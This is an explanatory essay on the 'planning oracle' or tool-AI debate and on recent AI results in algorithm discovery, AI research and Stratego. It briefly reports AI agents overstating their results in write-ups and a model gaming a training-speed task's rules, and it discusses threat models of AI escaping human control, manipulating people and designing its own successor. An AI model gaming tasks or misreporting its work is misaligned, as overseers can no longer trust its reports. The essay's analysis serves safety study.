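# Hard cognitive capabilities a planning AI would need for strategic and scientific tasks

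## What a planning oracle is and which tasks it would have to master

A planning oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) that works out how to reach a goal and shows the plan to people, who decide whether to act on it. The route planner on a phone is a simple example. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI from doing serious harm, use the term for a far more capable system that could take almost any goal, such as curing a disease or winning a trade negotiation, and return a better plan than human experts could produce. They contrast it with an agent, an AI that acts to achieve a goal.

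The idea took its standard form in a debate in 2011 and 2012. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been looking into the Singularity Institute, a small research charity concerned with the dangers of AI smarter than humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), he argued that the institute had overlooked an obvious option, which was to build software that only gives advice. He called this tool AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that such software would be much harder to build than it sounded, and he mentioned in passing a handful of tasks it would have to master.

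### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky had worked out his proposal a year earlier. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a phone call and six weeks of emails between him and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action should not report the answer and stop there.

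Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The user types in a destination, and the program returns directions and a map for inspecting the route. A user who dislikes a road can rule it out and get new directions. The program never drives the car. Karnofsky imagined an AI that would work the same way, except that the user would enter a larger goal, such as "become powerful". He defended this design, but he thought that a greedy or malicious user would make it dangerous.

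Three days later he turned the picture into pseudocode, an outline in the style of a computer program that leaves the difficult parts as named blanks. It goes like this:

1. Build a utility function from the user's request. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the user would prefer. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand a request as well as a person does.
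2. Take one action from the list of all possible actions and predict its outcome. The blank here is `prediction_function`. Its inputs are the action and a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process, and its output is a forecast of what would follow.
3. Score that outcome with the utility function. If the score beats the best one so far, keep the action and its score. Otherwise drop it. Then go back for the next action.
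4. When the list runs out, report the action with the best score. Karnofsky wanted `report` to work like the Google Maps display, which meant breaking the action into its parts and showing predictions for different times and different assumptions.

Suppose that someone asks for the quickest drive to the airport, so that the utility of a route is minus its driving time in minutes. The program predicts 42 minutes for the motorway and stores it with a score of −42. The ring road comes out at 38 minutes and takes the lead. The road through town would take 55, so the program drops it and displays the ring road. In symbols, with *D* for the data, *P* for the prediction function and *U* for the utility function, the program looks for

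best action = argmaxₐ U(P(a, D)),

which means the action *a* whose predicted outcome has the highest utility.

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky described a tool and an agent that run the same calculation and differ only in the last step. The tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate outcomes and the next-best actions, while the agent executes the best action. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what comes after it, which nearly all software of the time allowed. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, spoke its answers on television, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

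Yudkowsky called the same design a planning oracle. Karnofsky was wary of the word "oracle" because the institute's writings usually used it for an agent locked in a box, or one with a built-in goal of answering questions. The name matters little as long as it always means a system that finds a plan and reports it, leaving the decision to people.

Karnofsky wrote that `prediction_function` was the only blank in his pseudocode that had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing humans and computers. He expected researchers to fill it by finding out how people make predictions and then running that method on better hardware. His precedent was arithmetic. Once engineers knew how to make computers add, computers passed people almost overnight without having to rewrite their own code.

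Tallinn replied that `prediction_function` was exactly what worried him, and he later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky had suggested that a planner might design superweapons or cure every disease while remaining unable to improve its own prediction method. One of Tallinn's objections was that a planner weaker than humans at some skill, such as programming, could not predict what individual humans would do with that skill, and the world is full of humans using their skills. Karnofsky answered that it might be impossible for anyone to predict people precisely, since humans are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict where a given insect will go next. The disagreement matters for every task in which a plan's success depends on how other people act.

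### The four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky counted four hard, unexplained parts of a planning oracle, while Karnofsky saw only one. Yudkowsky's four are understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, searching through possible plans, and the report step. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they work.

The user's wishes would be hard to specify even without the ambiguity of English. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky offered a more exact version of his proposal, based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Programmers would compute AIXI's best policy and print it in readable form, but leave out any code for carrying it out. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's equation scores only the system's own sense data, a stream of ones and zeros. AIXI forecasts that stream by combining a huge range of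 possible programs, and nobody can tell which piece of which program represents a patient or a road, so the programmers have no way to write down a goal about patients. Yudkowsky said that even a toy version of the problem was unsolved. In that version, programmers must specify the goal of making gliders, a kind of moving pattern in the grid world of the Game of Life, for a system that can represent that world in any way.

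A planner's world model, which Karnofsky calls `prediction_function`, predicts what would follow from an action. Yudkowsky doubted that the brain contains a single prediction method to copy. People make their best plans by understanding the structure of a problem and then inventing a new tool for it, as they did when they wrote the program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the critique, raised a subtler problem. The function might predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program prints it, and these can differ. For example, a traffic app might recommend a street because it is quiet, but sending ten thousand drivers there would make it busy.

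Search is the part that picks which possible plans to examine. Karnofsky's loop examines all of them, which works for three routes to the airport. A plan with ten steps and thirty options at each step has 30¹⁰ versions, about 590 trillion, and a computer that checked a million every second would need almost nineteen years. Google Maps does not check every route either, Yudkowsky pointed out. To build something like it he would start with A* (pronounced "A-star"), a textbook method. A* extends partial routes outward from the starting point, and at every step it extends the one with the lowest value of

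f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the length of the route to point *n*, and h(n) is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance from *n* to the goal. On a road map, h(n) can be the straight-line distance to the destination. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* finds the shortest route. When that is too slow, programmers can multiply h(n) by a number *w* greater than 1, which usually makes the search move more directly toward the goal and examine fewer alternatives. This is called weighted A*, but the route it finds may be up to *w* times as long as the shortest one. If *w* is 1.5 and the best possible drive takes 40 minutes, the program might return one that takes 60.

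For few important goals can a planner estimate the remaining distance as easily as by measuring a straight line on a map. It is hard to say, for example, how far a half-finished research program is from a cure. Yudkowsky concluded that a general planner will at best return a good plan, never the optimal one, and that the plan will depend on which ideas its algorithm can easily generate as well as on the goal. Two oracles with the same utility function and world model could therefore recommend quite different plans.

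In the remaining step, the report, the planner explains the chosen plan and its consequences to the user. For a driving route, a blue line on a map is enough. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If a user asked why it recommended a pawn move, the true answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences with a numerical rating at the end of every branch. An oracle might also print a DNA sequence and state that the resulting protein cures cancer. People could not verify for themselves even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape, let alone that it would cure anyone.

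The basic safety question about planning oracles is whether people can judge a plan before carrying it out. People would want such a planner because it finds plans they would have missed, and for the same reason they may be unable to judge what it finds. A chess beginner cannot tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder until several moves later, and people could not start over if a plan for an epidemic failed. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, added that a terrible plan will read like a list of ordinary tasks (fund this laboratory, email that politician), and its readers will depend on the planner's own summary of where those tasks lead. People have long disputed whether reading the plan first makes a tool much safer than an agent. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled that he had once seen the tool-agent distinction as a likely reason for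 experts' lack of concern about AI, and wrote that he had since changed his view.

### The hard tasks

Yudkowsky listed the tasks in little more than a sentence. He had just argued, using the Rubik's Cube as an example, that an oracle able to beat human planners would need to do original research in computer science and write its own code. He then remarked that he was "not even going into what it would take" for it to "out-strategize any human, come up with a plan for persuading someone", solve scientific problems from experimental data as Einstein had, or "design a nanomachine", a machine with parts the size of molecules. In this reply he did not analyse the tasks, define success for any of them, or estimate which an oracle would master first.

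The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a more deliberate list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to describe what a very capable AI could do, and he thought familiar scores would be useless for this. Even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could achieve, because it might just have special-purpose tricks for IQ tests. So he listed six strategically important tasks and called great skill at any of them a cognitive superpower. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes the six tasks and their uses. They correspond to Yudkowsky's tasks as follows.

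| Yudkowsky's task (2012) | Bostrom's superpower (2014) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing better algorithms | Intelligence amplification | In part: Bostrom had in mind research that makes the AI itself smarter |
| Out-strategizing any human | Strategizing | Closely |
| Planning how to persuade someone | Social manipulation | Closely |
| Solving scientific problems from data | Technology research | In part: Bostrom stressed design more than discovery |
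| Designing a nanomachine | Technology research | Closely: nanotechnology is one of Bostrom's examples |
| (none) | Hacking | Only on Bostrom's list |
| (none) | Economic productivity | Only on Bostrom's list |

Strategy, persuasion and the design of advanced technology are on both lists, and the two men also largely agreed about programming. Hacking and making money appear only on Bostrom's, probably because he was describing an AI that acts for itself and needs hardware, funds and a way out of human control. An oracle that only prints plans has less obvious use for those two skills. Forecasting has no row of its own, but it belongs under strategy, because choosing well between two plans requires some idea of which is more likely to work. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which restates Bostrom's skills for engineers, lists forecasting right after strategic planning.

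Yudkowsky asked for a planner that beats any human, but Bostrom's standard is higher. He says an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so at most one AI could hold a given superpower at a time. Yudkowsky's standard is hard to test, and no experiment comes close to testing Bostrom's.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, points out parallels between his superpowers and the intermediate goals that he expected almost any advanced AI to adopt. Technology research, for example, corresponds to the goal of perfecting one's technology. For a planning oracle, the resemblance arises because almost every large goal involves other people, unsolved technical problems and somebody who would prefer a different outcome. A planner for large goals will therefore keep running into the same few tasks, which is why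 lists of this kind tend to converge.

### Four questions to ask of a result

Researchers have since tested AI on versions of all five of Yudkowsky's tasks. The tests differ so much that their results are hard to compare. For each test, it helps to know exactly what the researchers asked the system to do, which humans they compared it with, what feedback it had, and what a real plan would need beyond what the test covered.

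A test nearly always covers less than the capability it is named after. Strategy in Bostrom's sense means pursuing distant goals against intelligent opposition. A board game provides the opposition, but its rules are few and simple. Many games also lack hidden information, meaning facts that matter to a decision but that the decision-maker cannot see, such as an opponent's concealed pieces or a rival government's intentions. Negotiation depends mostly on handling this kind of information, so chess, which has almost none, does not test it well.

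A system can sometimes get full marks on a test by recalling the answer instead of doing the task the researchers had in mind. Most systems in recent tests are language models, AIs that developers first train to predict text and then train to answer questions, reason and use tools. Their training data cover much of what people have written, and may include the answer to a test or hints about it, a problem researchers call leakage. One defense is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. That works for forecasts but helps little with famous scientific discoveries, because the training data of any model trained on modern textbooks already include them.

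Even without leakage, a high score supports weaker conclusions about a machine than about a person. Employers can learn something from an exam because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who solves hard physics problems can usually solve easy ones too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI breaks this pattern, and that a system can combine superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject. It also argues that failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. This unevenness is a serious problem for a planner because one absurd step can ruin an otherwise brilliant plan.

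Whether a score counts as superhuman depends on the human baseline, meaning the people whose results researchers compare with the AI's and the conditions they worked under. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles. The average worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, gets about 64%, so o3 was superhuman, at least compared with people who had no special training and little reason to try hard. But to reach that score, o3 generated as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, at a cost above most people's annual salary. To make a fair comparison, researchers have to state who the humans were, how much time and help they had, and what the machine's answer cost.

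Feedback is probably the most neglected of the four. In 2011 Karnofsky noted that a program can teach itself chess by trial and error because its programmers know the rules completely and can simulate as many games as they like. Self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, depends on this. Mathematics has a similar source of feedback in formal proofs, which are written so that a computer program such as Lean can check every step. A system can try a million ideas and find out at once which of them hold. Karnofsky thought that learning general intelligence this way would take a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which seemed infeasible to him. Without such a simulation, language models have since become far more general than any game program, so the strong form of his claim now looks doubtful. The weaker form still matters because no simulator can reveal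 how a central bank will respond to a plan that nobody has ever tried, and results that depend on millions of practice rounds are weak evidence about a planner that gets only one attempt.

A real plan would need more than the test measures, partly because of practical obstacles in the world. Bostrom raised the possibility that a brilliant engineering AI would fail without broader skills, because somebody has to interpret the customer's request, deal with unexpected malfunctions and obtain the materials. The computer scientist Ernest Davis went further in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, rejecting the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a future supercomputer's relation to us with that of a man to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

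## Inventing an algorithm that people had not found

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue for this task. Each turn has a known effect, so a planner can solve the cube without forecasting anything or outwitting anyone, and only the search is hard. Even so, people took about thirty years to work out how many turns the worst position needs. According to *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, they spent the first fifteen proving that some position requires at least 20 turns, and the next fifteen developing a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer.

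The cube has about 43 quintillion positions (4.3 × 10¹⁹). A program that solved a thousand of them every second would need more than a billion years. Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge, who settled the question in 2010, found a way to solve positions in bulk. They split the positions into 2.2 billion sets, then used the cube's symmetries and a covering argument to reduce these to 56 million. They wrote a program that solved a whole set of 19.5 billion positions in about 20 seconds. The computation still took 35 processor-years on machines lent by Google. The program did not search for the shortest solution to each position, because any solution of 20 turns or fewer was good enough.

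Yudkowsky used this history as evidence that an oracle able to beat human planners must do original computer science. Finding a 20-turn solution took code that searches in a way no brain does, because the planning method people are born with will not produce one, however hard they think.

### Searching with an estimate

Weighted A* always extends the partial route with the lowest g + w · h, where *g* is the distance so far, *h* is an estimate of the distance left, and *w* is the weight on that estimate. A small road map shows what the weight does. A driver can get from Start to Goal through Ash (4 km, then 6 km) or through Birch (6 km, then 6 km). Here *h* is the straight-line distance to Goal, which is 6 km from Ash but only 2 km from Birch. Birch is just across the river from Goal, but the drive is longer because the bridge is far away.

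| Partial route | g | h | Value with w = 1 | Value with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Ash | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Start → Birch | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Start → Birch → Goal | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Start → Ash → Goal | 10 | 0 | 10 | never examined |

Ordinary A* (w = 1) tries Birch first and finds a 12 km route. It keeps searching because Ash has a value of 10, so a 10 km route might still exist. It extends Ash, finds that route and returns it. With w = 2, the route through Birch reaches Goal at a value of 12 while Ash has a value of 16, so the search stops. This takes less work, but the route is 2 km longer than the shortest one.

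A short proof shows that the route is never more than *w* times as long as the best one. Call the length of the best route C. Until the search finishes, some point *n* on the best route is waiting to be explored, with the correct value of g(n). Since the guess never overestimates, g(n) + h(n) is at most C, so g(n) + w · h(n) is at most w · C. The search always picks the lowest value, so it cannot accept a route longer than w · C while *n* is still waiting. In the example, the limit is 20 km.

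All this depends on a decent guess of the distance to the goal. The cube has no straight-line distance to measure, and nobody can tell by looking at a scrambled cube how far it is from solved.

### Does a planner have to invent anything?

Eli, a commenter on the reply, questioned Yudkowsky's step from the cube to original research, which he thought looked like the crux of the whole argument. He suspected that the human brain uses basically one general learning method, and that people pick up more specific mental procedures as they need them. If so, a planner with a good enough learning method might get good at cubes without it or anyone else inventing an algorithm for them.

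Two earlier programs help to judge this. In 1997 Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the first program to find shortest solutions for randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes. It used three tables to estimate how many turns remained. One listed the fewest turns needed to solve the eight corner pieces alone, for each of their 88 million arrangements. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so this number is never higher than the number of turns the whole cube needs. The other two tables did the same for groups of edge pieces, and the program used the largest of the three numbers in a variant of A* that needs less memory. It solved ten random cubes, typically in 18 turns, though a hard one could take weeks.

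Yudkowsky wrote that people still could not compute the minimum solution to all cubes. That was true of the full set of 43 quintillion positions, but Korf's program could already find the shortest solution for any one of them, given enough time. It used general methods. A* dates from 1968, and other researchers had used the same kind of table on a sliding-tile puzzle the year before Korf's program.

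DeepCubeA, which a team at the University of California, Irvine published in 2019, used a neural network instead of tables designed by people. The team trained the network on cubes scrambled from the solved state to estimate how many turns would solve them, then used this estimate in a version of weighted A*. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for about 60% of them. The guarantee above no longer holds because the network can overestimate the number of turns. People still designed the training procedure and the search.

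Eli's doubt therefore looks justified for solving a cube, which a planner with a textbook and a lot of computing time could do well without original research. The doubt is much less convincing for proving that 20 turns always suffice, which took people thirty years and which neither program comes close to doing. Where people already use the best textbook methods, a planner can do better only with more computing power or a better method. The cube argument holds in that narrower form, which raises the practical question of whether an AI can invent a better method at all.

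### Three numbers that add up to zero

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two classic problems, and an AI had found the central idea.

The first problem, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two pointers inward from the ends to look for two others that bring the sum to zero. That takes about n² steps for *n* numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The second problem, all-pairs shortest paths, asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, like the mileage table in a road atlas. Its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of research had sped up both methods without lowering either exponent. The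 new algorithms lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

These savings are useless in practice. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n². The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the work was cut in half, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures also leave out the fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

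The result matters because many researchers had come to think that the exponents could not fall. They turned this belief into two formal hypotheses and built much of a field, fine-grained complexity, on them. The field's main tool is the reduction, which turns a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. If a fast algorithm for problem B would yield one for 3SUM, anyone who believed that 3SUM was hard had a reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm for B. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls a large body of such hardness results "vacuous" now. The reductions remain correct, and some of them now yield faster algorithms for other problems, such as a slightly faster one for comparing two tree-shaped structures, a task that arises in the study of RNA. Other reductions only show that a fast algorithm for some problem would speed up 3SUM,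 so a faster 3SUM algorithm does not help with that problem. For example, nobody yet knows whether a computer can check a set of points for three on a line in substantially fewer than n² steps.

The algorithm answers a question about shared neighbours, to which other researchers had already reduced both problems. There are two large groups of *N* points each and a small middle group of *D* points, with links between the middle group and the large ones. Given a chosen set of pairs, each with one point from each large group, the task is to count the middle points linked to both points in each pair. Multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) gives the count for every possible pair at once. But there are *N*² possible pairs, so writing down the answers alone takes *N*² steps, and the aim is to take fewer. Checking only the chosen pairs is even slower when there are as many as *N*²/√*D*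 of them.

Fast matrix multiplication goes back to 1969, when Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Programs apply such a trick to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. This produces a tree of smaller and smaller products, with the actual multiplications at the tips of its branches. The new algorithm uses a different trick, which Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and Don Coppersmith adapted to long, thin matrices a year later. It visits only the tips of the tree needed for the chosen pairs.

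Pruning helps only if the chosen pairs together leave many tips unused. Each pair has one tip that no other pair uses, but it shares the rest with many others. With Schönhage's trick, the pairs share so many tips that N²/√D pairs need only about N²/D^(1/18) tips, which is fewer than N². The saving carries over to 3SUM and shortest paths.

The algorithm's ingredients had been in print for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in matrix multiplication, had tried similar approaches, including some based on the Coppersmith–Winograd identities that underlie the current speed records, but none worked. The human baseline for this result is therefore the whole field's work over several decades, including that of two experts who had come close to the right idea.

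An employee of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was using an internal research model on open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm that solves the related problem faster than anyone had thought possible, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) during the session, without human intervention. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it, connected it to reductions in the literature, worked out many of its consequences, and wrote it up so that others could follow it. Once the paper was complete, an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean.

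In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had not managed.

### The cheapest network

A second result required even less human input. Suppose a power company wants to connect several villages and knows the cost of a line between each pair of neighbours. The cheapest set of lines that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to add lines in order of cost, starting with the cheapest and skipping any that would close a loop.

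The sorting makes this slower than it has to be. Any program must read the list of possible lines, so the best possible running time is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the length of the list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had come "ridiculously" close to this. Their best method took linear time multiplied by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays at 4 or below for any network a computer could store. Another method was fully linear but relied on random choices. Whether a program could reach linear time without random choices was a major open question for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

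On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song answered yes in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the algorithm carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Like the 3SUM result, the algorithm will hardly speed up any real program, but its linear running time can be improved only by a constant factor, while the 3SUM exponent may still be lowered.

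Both algorithms appeared alongside many other mathematical results from AI systems. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, and AI systems later proved Aaronson's conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain logic puzzles must be. Some results showed that a fast method cannot exist, which a planner can use to avoid searching for one. For example, the day before Aaronson's November post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which implies that no short formula-like program built from additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent.

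One of the October results comes especially close to Yudkowsky's point about the cube. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's proof that five are not enough either shows that any valid colouring with five colours would imply a more orderly one, and then that the orderly kind cannot exist. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that the proof came from a clever search for a bigger arrangement, but it uses no such search. Gasarch, who has followed the problem as a computer scientist, calls this a clear case of search reaching its limits and a new approach taking over.

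When OpenAI published its 372 results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, although some had Lean certificates. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward one of the theorems, found its proof close to unreadable without AI help. The human contribution to the two algorithm papers therefore deserves attention. A formal check can establish that an algorithm works, but Alman, Vassilevska Williams, Khanna, Putterman and Song turned the ideas into something other researchers can use.

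### A training method the models had not seen

An oracle would also need better methods that no proof can certify, such as methods for training AI. Whether a new training method works depends on what happens when somebody trains a model with it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a test called InnovationEval to see whether models can invent such methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers picked a recent paper by human authors that the models had never seen. It introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a new method of their own that brought as large an improvement. They could run experiments, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

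OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method. They already knew of that method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and open access to the web to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as reviewers.

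The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They consulted AI reviewers dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

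The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The agents stopped with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of time or money does not explain the failures. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better. The failures were mostly errors of judgment about what would count as an answer and when to start over, and a planner facing an open-ended goal would need that kind of judgment.

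### Why proofs come more easily

Within a few months of each other, models from some of the same companies found algorithms that the best specialists had missed and failed to match one ordinary paper on training methods. The time and computing wasted on a wrong idea probably explain a good part of this difference. A model working on 3SUM can often discover by reasoning alone that an approach fails, and drop it after generating some text. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the whole session that produced the 3SUM algorithm would have cost $800. A model working on training methods has to train something, which takes hours of expensive computing. The outcome is noisy, so a small improvement may be luck, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

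Quick feedback is not enough by itself to produce a new algorithm, though. Researchers have built tasks in which agents try to speed up the training of a very small model and get a score soon after each attempt. Agents do well at these tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases of agents beating human experts. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran one such contest and cut off the agents' internet access, partly because agents in its earlier experiments had relied too heavily on existing solutions. Even so, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled known ones. Agents can also raise their scores in ways the task's designers did not intend. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training an image classifier as fast as possible, and found that the best model at the task was also the best at satisfying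 the letter of the rules while missing their purpose.

A failed proof gives a system more to work with than a disappointing training run does. The step where the argument breaks shows what to repair, while dozens of things could have caused a bad score. The goal is also clearer in mathematics. An exponent below 2 settles the 3SUM question, but nobody can write down in advance what would make a study of training methods worth publishing. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had particular trouble with that.

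Part of the gap may also come from how people choose the cases. Reports of AI mathematics feature the problems that the models solved. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe one successful session, which doesn't show how many others failed. Epoch AI picked one human success in advance and asked the models to equal it. Most human researchers would also fail if someone gave them a fixed budget and told them to match another team's best idea. A fairer comparison would fix a list of open mathematical problems beforehand and count the failures too. That might well shrink the gap, though it probably wouldn't remove it entirely, given how many famous problems were solved in the autumn of 2026.

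This distinction matters in practice for a planning oracle. If it is asked for the best railway timetable, it can calculate how good each candidate is, and inventing a better search algorithm would help directly. If it is asked for a cure for a disease, most of the ideas it needs will be more like training methods. It would have to propose experiments, wait for people to run them and decide from ambiguous results what to try next.

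### Building the next model

Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for much of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

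Such figures depend heavily on what the company counts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports another Anthropic figure, from June, that humans made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Claude leading about a quarter of the work two months later, unless most of the decisions were small ones inside projects that people led.

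Automating even a large share of research can bring only a modest speedup. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast for a share of 26%, and ten times as fast for 90%. The remaining human work limits the speedup, and for now that work seems to include much of the judgment that the agents lacked in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. Expensive experiments are another limit, because even a model that has a thousand good ideas a day needs computers to test them.

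The safety concern is that AI could overcome these limits quickly. An AI that invents better training methods helps build a more capable successor, which may then be better at inventing training methods. Anthropic said in June that a system able to design its own successor without human help did not yet exist but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a category of risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold. However, one of the models, Sol, had helped with the later stages of training another, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page card does not mention this.

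An oracle that only prints plans would still have this problem. Yudkowsky wrote that preventing an oracle from modifying itself would remove only one dimension of the work of making it safe. If an oracle can do original computer science, people can ask it to design a better oracle, or its best plan for curing a disease may begin with building one. Engineers who followed that plan would be making the modification for it.

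## Beating the best human players at Stratego and Diplomacy

Yudkowsky's next task was to out-strategize any human. Chess and Go test only part of this, because both players see the whole board.

Stratego, a board wargame, adds hidden information: each player can see where the enemy's pieces stand but not what they are. In 2025 a program called Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

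### What the hidden pieces do to the game

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in the four nearest rows of a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. The Marshal has the highest rank but loses if a Spy attacks it. Each player's six Bombs and Flag can never move, and a Bomb defeats any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

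Many of the pieces are identical, such as the six Bombs and eight Scouts. Allowing for that, one side can arrange its army in

40! / (6! · 8! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

ways. For both armies together the number is above 10⁶⁶, the figure that Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, give for the game. In Texas hold'em poker, by contrast, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands. The best poker programs use methods whose cost grows with the amount of hidden information, so they are useless for Stratego.

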